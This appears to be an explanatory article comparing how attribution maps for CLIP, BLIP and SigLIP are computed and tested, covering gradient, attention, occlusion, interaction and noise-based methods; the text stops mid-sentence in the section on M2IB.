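# Why vision-language models look at different parts of the same image, and what this says about shared representations

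## CLIP, BLIP and the maps drawn from them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and scores how well they match, describes the image in words, or answers questions about it. Two early and widely used examples are CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and BLIP, which the software company Salesforce published in 2022. Given a photograph and a caption, either model returns a matching score, which measures how well the text fits the image. To find out what in the photograph produced the score, researchers draw an attribution map, a heat map showing how much each region contributed. Two models can both give a high score while their maps highlight different regions. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) matched a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, to its name, and the map for BLIP highlighted the fins while the map for CLIP highlighted the body.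 How to interpret such a difference depends on how each model computes its score and how the researcher drew the map.

### How CLIP scores a pair

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two separate networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The image network in most work on attribution maps is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into a vector of its own (a token), and adds one extra token, the class token, that belongs to no patch. In every layer a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mix of the others; the weights in that mix are the attention weights. After the last layer CLIP keeps only the class token and passes it through a linear projection to give the image vector $F_I$.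 The text network does much the same with pieces of words and takes its vector $F_T$ from the marker that closes the sentence. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$S(I,T)=\cos(F_I,F_T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

At no point does a word meet a patch. All contact between caption and picture happens in this one product of two finished vectors.

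Contrastive training gives the vectors their positions. Radford and colleagues fed CLIP batches of $N$ image-text pairs and had it work out which of the $N\times N$ possible pairings were real. Training raises the cosine for the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2-N$. With image vectors $x_i$ and text vectors $y_i$ scaled to length one, and a learned scale factor $t$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

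The first term measures how well the model picks out the text that belongs to image $i$ from the batch, and the second how well it picks out the image that belongs to text $i$. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones. They trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They had first tried training a model to predict each caption word for word, but switched to the contrastive task because it taught the model to recognise objects far more efficiently.

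A cue is any property of an image that a model's output depends on, such as an object part, a colour, a texture or a background. Contrastive training leaves the choice of cues largely open, because its loss doesn't refer to any place in the image and depends only on how well the model separates the right caption from the wrong ones. If green grass separates the captions as well as the outline of a cow does, the loss is just as low.

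### What BLIP does differently

BLIP also has a vision transformer for images, but Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained it on three objectives at once. The first is a contrastive loss close to CLIP's. The second is image-text matching, in which the model decides whether a text belongs to an image. For this task, the text passes through a version of the text network with a cross-attention step added to every block, where each text token takes in a weighted mix of the image-patch vectors. An extra text token gathers the result, and a small final layer, the matching head, classifies the pair as "matched" or "unmatched". To make the task harder, the training procedure favours mismatched pairs to which the contrastive part gives a high score. The third objective is captioning, in which BLIP predicts the text word by word from the image. Captioning and matching use the same cross-attention layers,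 so learning to write captions also affects the layers used to compute the matching score.

The training data also differ. Li and colleagues started with 14 million images and later used 129 million, including two collections with human-written descriptions, COCO and Visual Genome. Captions from the web often describe little of what is visible. One picture came with the text "from bridge near my house", while BLIP's captioner produced "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The team used one copy of the model to write such synthetic captions and another to remove captions, web or synthetic, that did not match their image, then trained a new model on the rest. On COCO this raised the share of images for which the right caption ranked first from 78.4 to 80.6 percent. Training on captions that describe visible objects should encourage a model to encode those objects, though the retrieval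 figures do not test which cues it uses.

BLIP therefore has two ways of scoring a pair. The contrastive score is a cosine between two separately computed vectors, as in CLIP. The matching score comes from the head that processes text and patches together. Li and colleagues used both for retrieval. On COCO, they picked the 256 best candidates by the contrastive score, which takes little compute, and re-ranked those by the matching score. The model card for one released version, Salesforce's *blip itm base coco*, shows a single setting that switches between the two. "BLIP's map" for a picture and a caption is ambiguous unless we know which score it explains, and only the contrastive score comes from the same kind of computation as CLIP's.

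### SigLIP and today's generative models

Newer models keep much of this design. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which has CLIP's two networks but judges each image-text pair as a match or a mismatch without comparing it to the rest of the batch. Its successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), added a captioning objective that also ties phrases to regions, and further losses that improve the vectors of individual patches.

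*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes most current generative models as joining an image encoder of this family to a large language model through a small connector. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from a SigLIP 2 encoder and merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token for the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). TechNode reports that Alibaba has since released the weights of a Qwen4 model with image input (*Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). The open models in *Molmo2* (2026) can also point to objects in an image when asked. All of these models produce text rather than a matching score, so a map for them has to explain some other number, such as the probability of one word in the answer.

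### Three ways to draw a map

Suppose a photograph is cut into only four patches, showing a dog, a frisbee, grass and sky, and CLIP scores its match with the caption "a dog playing with a frisbee" at 0.30. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Patch | Attention weight | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Gradient-based value | Score with patch hidden | Occlusion value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
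| Dog | 0.20 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Frisbee | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Sky | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The attention map takes no further calculation. In each layer the model computes, for the class token and every patch $i$, a weight

$$a_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $q_{\text{cls}}$ and $k_i$ are vectors derived from the class token and the patch, $d$ is their length, and the softmax makes all the weights add up to one. (The missing 0.10 in the table is the class token's weight on itself.) Laid back on the grid and enlarged to the size of the photograph, these weights are the picture that papers often show as "attention". A real model has many layers with several sets of weights each, so whoever draws the map must pick or average. In CLIP the result is the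 same for every caption, because the image network never receives the text. BLIP's cross-attention weights do change with the caption. In neither model are the weights an attribution by themselves: they set how much of a patch's vector enters the mix, and a large share of the sky vector may raise the score, lower it, or cancel out two layers later.

A gradient-based map brings the score in. The best-known recipe, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), was made for convolutional networks, an older design whose layers keep the image's spatial layout. It measures how the score $S$ would respond to a small change in each internal feature $k$, averages that response over the $n$ patches to get a weight for the feature, and then adds up the weighted features patch by patch, setting negative totals to zero:

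$$\alpha_k=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{ik}},\qquad L_i=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $A_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ at patch $i$. If the weights in the example are 0.5 for the first feature and −0.25 for the second, the dog patch gets $0.5\times4=2$, and grass gets $0.5-1=-0.5$, which becomes zero.

Grad-CAM does not specify which of a transformer's internal vectors to use as $A$. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close variant to such models and found that most do not fully describe how they adapted it. CLIP's score uses only the class token, so the patch tokens of the last layer do not affect the score and have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to go back one layer to apply Grad-CAM to CLIP.

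A researcher can make an occlusion map without access to the inside of the model, by hiding a patch of the image, running the model again, and recording how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by sliding a grey square over photographs given to an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into fixed categories and takes no text. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and with the face hidden and the ball in view, the top answer became "tennis ball". Occlusion takes more computation than a gradient, which needs only a single forward and backward pass. A common CLIP version divides its input into 196 patches, so hiding each one once takes 196 extra runs.

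In the invented example, for the same model, photograph and caption, the attention map peaks on the sky, the gradient-based map on the dog and the occlusion map on the frisbee. Maps from two different models are comparable only if the same method produced both, and even then the method may suit one model better than the other.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A map can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the output actually depends on, and the usual tests for it come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. In the deletion test, one removes pixels from the image in the order of the map, most important first, and records the model's output after each step. A faithful map makes the output collapse early. Insertion runs the other way: pixels appear in the same order on an empty or blurred canvas, and the output should climb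 early. With $s_n$ for the output after step $n$ of $N$, the area under either curve is in practice an average,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n$$

and a good map has a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion. In the four-patch example the attention map removes the sky first and the score stays at 0.30; the gradient-based map removes the dog and leaves 0.21; the occlusion map removes the frisbee and leaves 0.18. The occlusion map was bound to win that first step, since it ranks patches by the very operation that the test performs.

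Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't rely on human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that highlights the road correctly shows what the classifier uses, but fails a comparison with a hand-drawn box around the car. Removing pixels can also mislead, however. A classifier can mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion, they painted over regions with a constant value.

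The two tests also favour different maps. Deletion begins at the real photograph and its early steps stay close to it, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out, whereas insertion from a black canvas begins far from any natural image and favours maps that spread high values over secondary details. Zhao and colleagues saw this difference with CLIP. They removed or added 0.5 percent of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and measured how often CLIP still picked the right one of 1,000 category names. A rival method that gives nearly uniform high values to the whole object did about as well as theirs on insertion but poorly on deletion, because a flat map does not rank the object's pixels for removal. Areas under the curve computed from CLIP's cosine and from a BLIP matching probability are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly between models. Accuracy, which Zhao and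 colleagues recorded, at least has the same units for both.

### Two meanings of "shared representation"

People who work on CLIP often use "shared representation" to mean the joint embedding space, where one model places both images and text so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" can be compared by the angle between their vectors. CLIP and the contrastive part of BLIP each have their own such space, so a cosine between CLIP's vector for a photograph and BLIP's vector for a caption is meaningless, even if the vectors have the same number of dimensions. Training does not even fix the directions of the axes. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all of CLIP's image and text vectors leaves every score unchanged, because $(RF_I)\cdot(RF_T)=F_I\cdot F_T$.

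In the other sense, a representation is shared between two models if both encode the same inputs in a similar way, for example if photographs that lie close together for CLIP also lie close together for BLIP. The models' representational similarity is how alike their encodings are by some stated measure. When their attribution maps differ, the question is how similar the models are in this sense. Knowing that each model has its own joint embedding space does not answer this question, because both models could match every photograph to its caption and still place quite different photographs close together.

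## CLIP and BLIP side by side on the same image and text

Zhao and colleagues built Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method for mapping CLIP's matching score. They ran it on BLIP and on an ordinary image classifier to show that it works on other transformers, not to compare CLIP with BLIP. Besides the tench, they describe a photograph paired with "a dog is playing with a frisbee", for which BLIP's map gives more weight to the dog and CLIP's gives more to the frisbee. They compared the maps by eye and reported no measure of how much they differ. Interpreting the difference depends first on what Grad-ECLIP measures at each patch.

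### From the matching score to a value for each patch

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the vector that a token already has. The class token that leaves the last layer is therefore its starting vector $x$ plus everything the layers have added. Let $o^{(t)}$ be what attention adds in layer $t$, counting backwards from the last layer at $t=0$, and let $P$ be the projection that turns the finished class token into the image vector. Then

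$$F_I\approx P(x)+\sum_t P\big(o^{(t)}\big)$$

With both vectors scaled to length one, the matching score is their dot product, so it splits up in the same way:

$$S\approx F_T\cdot P(x)+\sum_t F_T\cdot P\big(o^{(t)}\big)$$

Each term in the sum is one layer's share of the score. The split is approximate because each layer also applies normalisation and a small nonlinear network to the token, and the derivation treats both as linear.

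For image maps, Zhao and colleagues use the last layer alone. In that layer, attention builds $o$ by mixing the patches' value vectors $v_i$ (the content each patch passes on) in proportion to the attention weights $a_i$, so that $o=\sum_i a_i v_i$. They then approximate the score by a weighted sum of the components of $o$, known as channels, and choose the weights that give the approximation the same slope as the real score:

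$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

A channel gets a large weight if a slight increase in it would raise the score for this particular caption. In CLIP the caption affects the image map only through these weights. Putting the two formulas together turns the score into a sum over patches:

$$S\approx\sum_i a_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

Each patch's term could already serve as its value on the map. The trouble is the attention weights, because the softmax concentrates nearly all of the weight on a handful of patches. If the products of query and key for three patches are 2, 6 and 10, the softmax gives the third patch 98 percent of the weight and the second less than 2 percent. A map with these weights looks almost the same as the raw attention map. Grad-ECLIP therefore uses a "loosened" attention, which rescales the products linearly so that the smallest becomes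 0 and the largest 1. The three patches then get 0, 0.5 and 1. With $m$ and $M$ for the smallest and largest product in the image, the final value of patch $i$ is

$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i-m}{M-m}$$

After this replacement, the patch values no longer add up to the last layer's share of the score, and the cut-off at zero removes every patch that lowers the score.

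The maps also depend on which layers and how many attention heads are used. Using the last layer alone gave cleaner maps than adding up several layers. The model's attention normally runs in twelve parallel "heads", each with its own softmax over a slice of the channels, but Zhao and colleagues use a single head when they draw a map. With all twelve heads, the maps also highlight some of the object's surroundings, and individual heads highlight different regions. The published CLIP maps therefore come from a slightly altered computation, and nobody has measured whether the same change affects BLIP more than CLIP.

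### Which BLIP score the map belongs to

Zhao and colleagues do not state which released version of BLIP they used, or whether their maps explain its cosine or the output of its matching head. The cosine is more likely, because Grad-ECLIP relies on a roughly linear relation between the last layer's attention output and the finished image vector, which holds for the contrastive half of BLIP about as well as for CLIP. They exclude ALBEF, an earlier Salesforce model, because it adds attention layers that fuse image and text after the two encoders. BLIP's matching head uses the same kind of layers. All the patch tokens feed into these layers, so the class token is no longer the only route from the image to the score. One can still compute gradients, but the sum over patches above leaves out most of what produces the score.

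Salesforce's tutorial for its own explanation library, *Integrated-gradient for visual language tasks*, instead loads BLIP's image-text matching model. It also resizes the photograph to 384 pixels a side, while common CLIP versions use 224. With patches 16 pixels wide, BLIP gets 576 patches and CLIP gets 196. If the BLIP version behind the tench map had such a fine grid, a thin fin would have filled several patches for BLIP and perhaps only part of one for CLIP, and some of the difference between the two models would come from resolution.

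### Bananas and chest X-rays

Most of the other Grad-ECLIP images show one CLIP model with different inputs. For a photograph of a banana and the text "banana", the high values lie on the yellow surface. For a pencil sketch without colour, they follow the curve of the fruit. For a coloured drawing, they lie on the coloured area, not on the black outline. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP relies on yellow more than on the curved shape when both are available.

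This goes further than the maps can support, because a heat map shows where the relevant areas are but not which property of them the model uses. The yellow surface of a banana also has a texture, so a map that covers it fits either cue. A second experiment offers some indirect support. On 50 computer-generated pictures of simple solids, the researchers compared the maps for attribute words with the true outlines of the objects described. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour words, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location. CLIP evidently connects the word "red" with red things quite well, so colour is a plausible cue for bananas, but this doesn't show that CLIP uses it. The tench maps have the same limitation, since "fins" and "body" are locations, and the cue at either could be an outline, a colour or the pattern of the scales.

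In the X-ray example, Zhao and colleagues took a chest X-ray with its report text and drew maps for OpenAI's original CLIP and for a copy fine-tuned on X-rays and their descriptions. The original's map covers the whole lobe of the lung, and the highest-scoring words in the text are "defined" and "lobe". The fine-tuned copy's map marks the abnormality, and its top words are "defined opacities largely". The image, text, architecture and mapping method are the same in both cases, so only the extra training can explain the difference. CLIP and BLIP differ in architecture, objective and data all at once, so differences between their maps can't be attributed to any one of these.

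### How far two image-text pairs go

A single pair shows that two models can produce different-looking maps when scoring the same match, but not how often this happens. Even if the researchers had drawn the tench and the frisbee at random, a difference in both would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with maps that differ in as few as 22 percent of cases (0.224 squared is 0.05). They do not report how they picked the two, and examples in papers are seldom chosen at random. The comparison also lacks a baseline. Two copies of CLIP trained from different random starting points might produce maps that differ as much as these, in which case the difference would have little to do with BLIP. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a small set of examples limits the credibility of conclusions drawn from heat maps, and that no mapping method is perfectly faithful.

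Another possible reading of the frisbee example is that the two models treat the image in much the same way. In a test on 60 COCO photographs, CLIP's map for a two-word phrase was nearly the sum of its maps for the single words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for matching adjective-noun and verb-noun phrases. Multiplying the two maps gave only 0.79 and 0.72. If sentences behave like phrases, and BLIP behaves like CLIP, then both models may link "dog" to the dog and "frisbee" to the frisbee, while one gives "dog" more weight within the sentence. Running Grad-ECLIP on each word alone would not settle this, because the map for a lone word doesn't show how much that word counts in the sentence.

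### Splitting the score into pairs of words and patches

An interaction measures how much two inputs, here a word and an image patch, contribute together beyond what each contributes separately. The invented values below show two models that connect words and patches in the same way but produce different heat maps.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" with dog patch | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| "dog" with frisbee patch | −0.02 | −0.02 |
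| "frisbee" with dog patch | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| "frisbee" with frisbee patch | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Heat map, dog patch (sum) | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Heat map, frisbee patch (sum) | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Model A's heat map peaks on the dog and model B's on the frisbee, as with BLIP and CLIP. The first four rows show that the models differ only in emphasis. If model A had instead connected the word "frisbee" with the dog's open mouth, its heat map might have looked the same.

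Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate such numbers with a method named FIxLIP. They hide random subsets of patches and words, record the model's score $\nu(M)$ for each set $M$ of inputs left visible, and fit the scores with a formula that has one term per input and one per pair:

$$\nu(M)\approx e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

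Each part of the image and caption stays visible with probability $p$. When $p$ is above one half, most of both usually remains, so the model mostly receives inputs that resemble natural ones. The best-fitting $e_{ij}$ are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. They come from game theory, where the Banzhaf index measures how much a player adds on average to the possible coalitions of the others. The formula $e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$ combines the pairs into single values for an ordinary heat map. The pairs can't be recovered from these values, and positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum.

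An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens together form 25,425 pairs, so the fit needs many scores. Because CLIP encodes images and text in separate networks, the method can encode 1,000 masked images and 100 masked captions once each, then combine them into 100,000 scores. BLIP's matching head would have to run its fusion layers again for every combination.

In one example, the caption describes a doll suspended between two parking meters. The strongest interaction is between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heat map would highlight this patch on a parking meter, and a reader might think the model used it to recognize the meter.

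Baniecki and colleagues also used the method to compare models. They joined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and named between one and four of the objects in the text. They then computed what share of the total word-patch interaction had the expected sign, which is positive between a word and the photograph of its object and negative between the word and the other photographs. With four objects, a plain Grad-ECLIP map for CLIP scores 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of a random map, because the same map is used for all four words. The interactions scored far higher, and their scores differed between models. In the model names below, B and L stand for base and large, and the last number is the patch width in pixels.

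| | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, one object | 0.83 | not tested | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32, four objects | 0.85 | not tested | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16, one object | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16, four objects | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/16, one object | not tested | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ViT-L/16, four objects | not tested | 0.84 | 0.85 |

SigLIP 2 separates the objects somewhat more cleanly than CLIP at both base sizes. At the large size, it no longer leads the first SigLIP. The gaps are modest compared with the variation between individual pictures (standard deviation up to 0.11). The test sets also differed slightly, because the SigLIP models' tokeniser splits "goldfish" and "ipod" into pieces and the team left those words out for them. Two models can also reach the same figure with different patches inside the right photograph, so the table compares how cleanly the interactions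 separate the objects but gives little indication of whether they match across models.

The team's side-by-side pictures address that second matter more directly, but they are again a few selected cases. They compare CLIP with SigLIP 2, and CLIP's ViT-B/32 version with its ViT-B/16 version. The different patch grids alone make an exact comparison difficult. CLIP's ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 into 196, while SigLIP 2 uses 64 patches of the same width as ViT-B/32's because it takes a slightly larger image. In one picture with a clock and a sign, a patch containing the letter T and part of an O interacts strongly with another patch of the same word and with "town" in the caption. At a different patch width, the letters fall into different patches, so there is no identical region to compare.

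### Several CLIP models on thousands of captions

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, reach word-patch values by way of gradients. They start from what an image $a$ and a caption $b$ contribute jointly, compared with a black image $r_a$ and an empty caption $r_b$:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{ij}A_{ij}$$

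Because CLIP's two networks never exchange information before the final product, this quantity breaks up exactly into pairs of one image feature $i$ and one text feature $j$:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ measures how strongly component $k$ of the image vector responds to image feature $i$, averaged over 50 steps between the black image and the real one, and $J^b_{kj}$ does the same for the text. Summing over the features of one patch and one word gives the value of that pair. The derivation fails if the networks depend on each other, so the method can't be applied to BLIP's matching head, for much the same reason that Grad-ECLIP can't.

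The team applied this to about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO in which people had drawn a box around each object. They computed the share of positive attribution for an object's name in the caption that fell inside the object's box. The table gives the median share in percent for six models of ViT-B/16 size. OpenAI trained the first, and the other five are open reimplementations trained on different collections of web data.

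| Model or training data | As released | After fine-tuning on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 |

This is much stronger evidence than a pair of pictures that models of nearly the same design can produce different maps for the same words and images. Most of the spread is between OpenAI's model and the rest. The five reimplementations are within 11 points of one another, not much more than the range among OpenAI's own versions with different image networks (63.5 for ViT-B/32, 66.3 for a convolutional network, 72.3 for ViT-B/16). Fine-tuning for five passes through the COCO training captions, with the ordinary contrastive loss and no information about boxes, raised the figure by more than 20 points for three of the models, including 33.9 points for the DataComp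 model. In one photograph, the released LAION model's attribution for "surfboard" was negative on the surfboard, but clearly positive after fine-tuning. Results also differ greatly between objects. In the released LAION model, the average share inside the box was 92 percent for sheep and 7 percent for snowboards.

A map can be correct even if only a small share of it falls inside the object's box. If a model recognises a snowboard by the snow and the rider, a correct map will highlight those too. Moeller and colleagues sorted about 200 poor cases for each of three models and found that roughly half came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, whose objects usually appear together. This is consistent with a real reliance on context. They also found that a word's attribution to its own object was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, while its attribution to a different object in the picture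 was negative in 65.6 percent. Grad-ECLIP sets negative values to zero, so the published maps cannot show whether CLIP and BLIP differ in how strongly a mismatched object lowers the score.

However, both methods read the patches near the end of the network, after many rounds of attention have mixed each patch with the others, so the vector at a fin's position may contain a good deal of information about the body.

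### A method that finds coherent maps everywhere

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, report more uniform results across models. Their method uses a standard clustering procedure to sort an image's patches into groups with similar vectors, seven in their illustrations. It then blocks attention to one group at a time in every layer and records how far the matching score falls. On the resulting map, every patch in a group gets the same value, in proportion to that fall. They tested the method on two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and on a large SigLIP model. They describe the maps as coherent and aligned with objects in all three, and conclude that the method is independent of the model.

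Some of that coherence comes from how the maps are made. A map of at most seven flat regions will look orderly for any encoder that gives neighbouring patches similar vectors, and it can show little of the kind of difference seen in the tench. If the fins and body fall into the same group, they get the same value even if the model treats them differently. Two coherent maps can also highlight different objects, and Agarwal and colleagues do not measure how much the maps of different models overlap.

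Their larger experiment compared 18 CLIP and SigLIP models and found differences between them. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. For each wrong answer, they drew a map for the class the model had picked and checked whether it lay mainly on the foreground or the background. The map lay mainly on the background for 14.0 percent of the errors of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 36.0 percent of those of a SigLIP 2 model with the same patch width. Smaller patches went with a lower share of background errors among models trained on DataComp (14.2 against 23.6 percent), but a slightly higher share among OpenAI's models (15.6 against 14.0 percent).

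The models agreed better on which objects depend on their surroundings. Classes that lost much accuracy in new surroundings with one model mostly did so with the others, and elephants and zebras lost little accuracy across models. Agarwal and colleagues therefore attribute the background effect mainly to the classes and the data. But even closely related models sometimes differed. On barn spiders, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost about 80 percent of its accuracy in new surroundings, while ViT-B/16 lost about 20 percent. Neither these 18 models nor those compared in the two interaction studies included a BLIP, so the tench and the frisbee remain the direct evidence for how CLIP and BLIP differ.

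## How much of the difference comes from the mapping method

The CLIP and BLIP maps of the tench both came from Grad-ECLIP, so the choice of method can't explain why they differ, unless Grad-ECLIP suits one model better. Tests of several methods on a single model give an idea of how large such effects can be.

### One CLIP model, eight kinds of map

Zhao and colleagues ran eight mapping methods on the same CLIP ViT-B/16. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion and insertion tests and drew each map for the true class name. They also checked whether the highest point of the map lay on the object in 12,419 photographs with outlined objects.

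| Method | What the map is made from | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Peak on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Attention weights of the last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 12% |
| Rollout | Attention weights of all layers, combined | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 14% |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and patch vectors | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 18% |
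| M2IB | Noise added to the features | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 26% |
| GAME | Attention weights and gradients | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 47% |
| MaskCLIP | Similarity of each patch to the text | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 40% |
| CLIP Surgery | The same, with altered attention | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 58% |
| Grad-ECLIP | Gradients, value vectors and loosened attention | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 89% |

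Every row uses the same model, photographs and class names, yet in at least 77 percent of the photographs (89 minus 12) the Grad-ECLIP map peaks on the object while the attention map peaks somewhere else. This difference is larger than the one between CLIP and BLIP on the tench, where both highlighted regions are part of the fish.

The deletion and insertion figures are more direct evidence of faithfulness than the position of the peak. Grad-ECLIP does best on deletion and ties with CLIP Surgery on insertion. The negative differences are harder to interpret. Each test stops after half of the pixels, so deletion uses images that are at least half intact, while insertion uses images that are at most half complete. A random pixel order would therefore probably give a negative difference too. The comparison includes no random map, so we can't tell whether raw attention does worse than chance.

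The ranking also depends on the text. When Zhao and colleagues used COCO captions instead of class names and measured how often CLIP found the right image, CLIP Surgery dropped from second place to fifth. Grad-CAM dropped from sixth to last, below raw attention.

The number of layers used can matter as much as the choice of method. On the same caption test, Grad-ECLIP's insertion-minus-deletion figure is 0.033 with the last layer alone, −0.044 with the maps of the last four layers added up, and −0.183 with eight. Adding up four layers, which Grad-ECLIP's derivation allows, therefore gives maps about as faithful as the raw attention weights, which score −0.046.

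### Why similarity maps of CLIP come out reversed

The simplest way to make a CLIP map depend on the caption is to treat each patch as a small image. This method takes the patch's vector from the last layer, applies the projection that normally produces the image vector, and computes the cosine with the text vector. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that these maps tend to be reversed, with higher values on the background than on the named object. They saw this in convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, and also in Grad-CAM maps.

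Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the attention layers. In the last layer, the patch with the highest score draws heavily on patches that show something else. Their remedy, CLIP Surgery, computes the attention from the value vectors alone, so each patch mixes mainly with patches that resemble it. This raised the average overlap between the maps and the true outlines by 22 to 36 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP. But the improved map comes from a computation that CLIP doesn't perform when it scores an image against a caption. The team also drew maps for an empty text, and these resembled the stray spots in the maps for real class names, so part of what a similarity map highlights doesn't depend on the caption.

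Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, measured the reversal patch by patch in a large CLIP model with 576 patches, using photographs in which people had outlined the object a phrase describes. When they ranked all patches by similarity to the phrase, the patches on the object clustered near the bottom. The same happened in MetaCLIP, a reimplementation with different training data, and in SigLIP, which was trained with a different loss.

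They then gave only some of CLIP's patches to a segmentation model, which outlines the object named in a phrase. Averaged over four settings between 29 and 288 patches, the overlap between the model's outline and the true one was 52.7 percent with the patches most similar to the phrase, 65.0 percent with random patches and 66.1 percent with the least similar ones. High similarity is clearly a poor guide to where the object is. The evidence that low similarity is a good guide is much weaker, because the least similar patches beat random ones by only 1.1 points.

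Lee and Choi attribute the reversal to contrastive training. The loss aligns only the class token with the marker that closes the sentence, and it affects the patches indirectly, in proportion to the attention the class token gives them. They argue that patches on the object therefore receive a weak training signal and keep local detail that has little in common with the caption as a whole. The text vector also has a weakness, because in the last layer of the text network the closing marker puts 68 percent of its attention on the opening marker and only 14 percent on the words that describe the object. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested its own by training a model differently.

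A similarity map describes the last layer's patch vectors, which CLIP doesn't use to compute its score, so the reversal doesn't show that CLIP matches captions to backgrounds. Grad-ECLIP traces the computation that produces the score, and its maps usually peak on the object.

The reversal may be weaker or absent in BLIP, because BLIP's captioning and matching losses train the patch vectors directly, while CLIP's loss does not. Neither team tested this. If it is, similarity maps from the two models could look like opposites even when both scores depend on the same object.

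### Maps made with noise

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, built their maps in a different way. Their method, M2IB, adds noise to the image's features partway through the network and looks for the features that must stay free of noise if the image is to keep matching the caption. Let $f$ be the features at the chosen layer, and let $\lambda$ hold one value between 0 and 1 for each of them. The network then continues from

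$$Z=\lambda\odot f+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. A feature with $\lambda=1$ passes through unchanged, and with $\lambda=0$ only noise gets through. For each image-caption pair, a short optimisation of ten steps adjusts $\lambda$ to maximise

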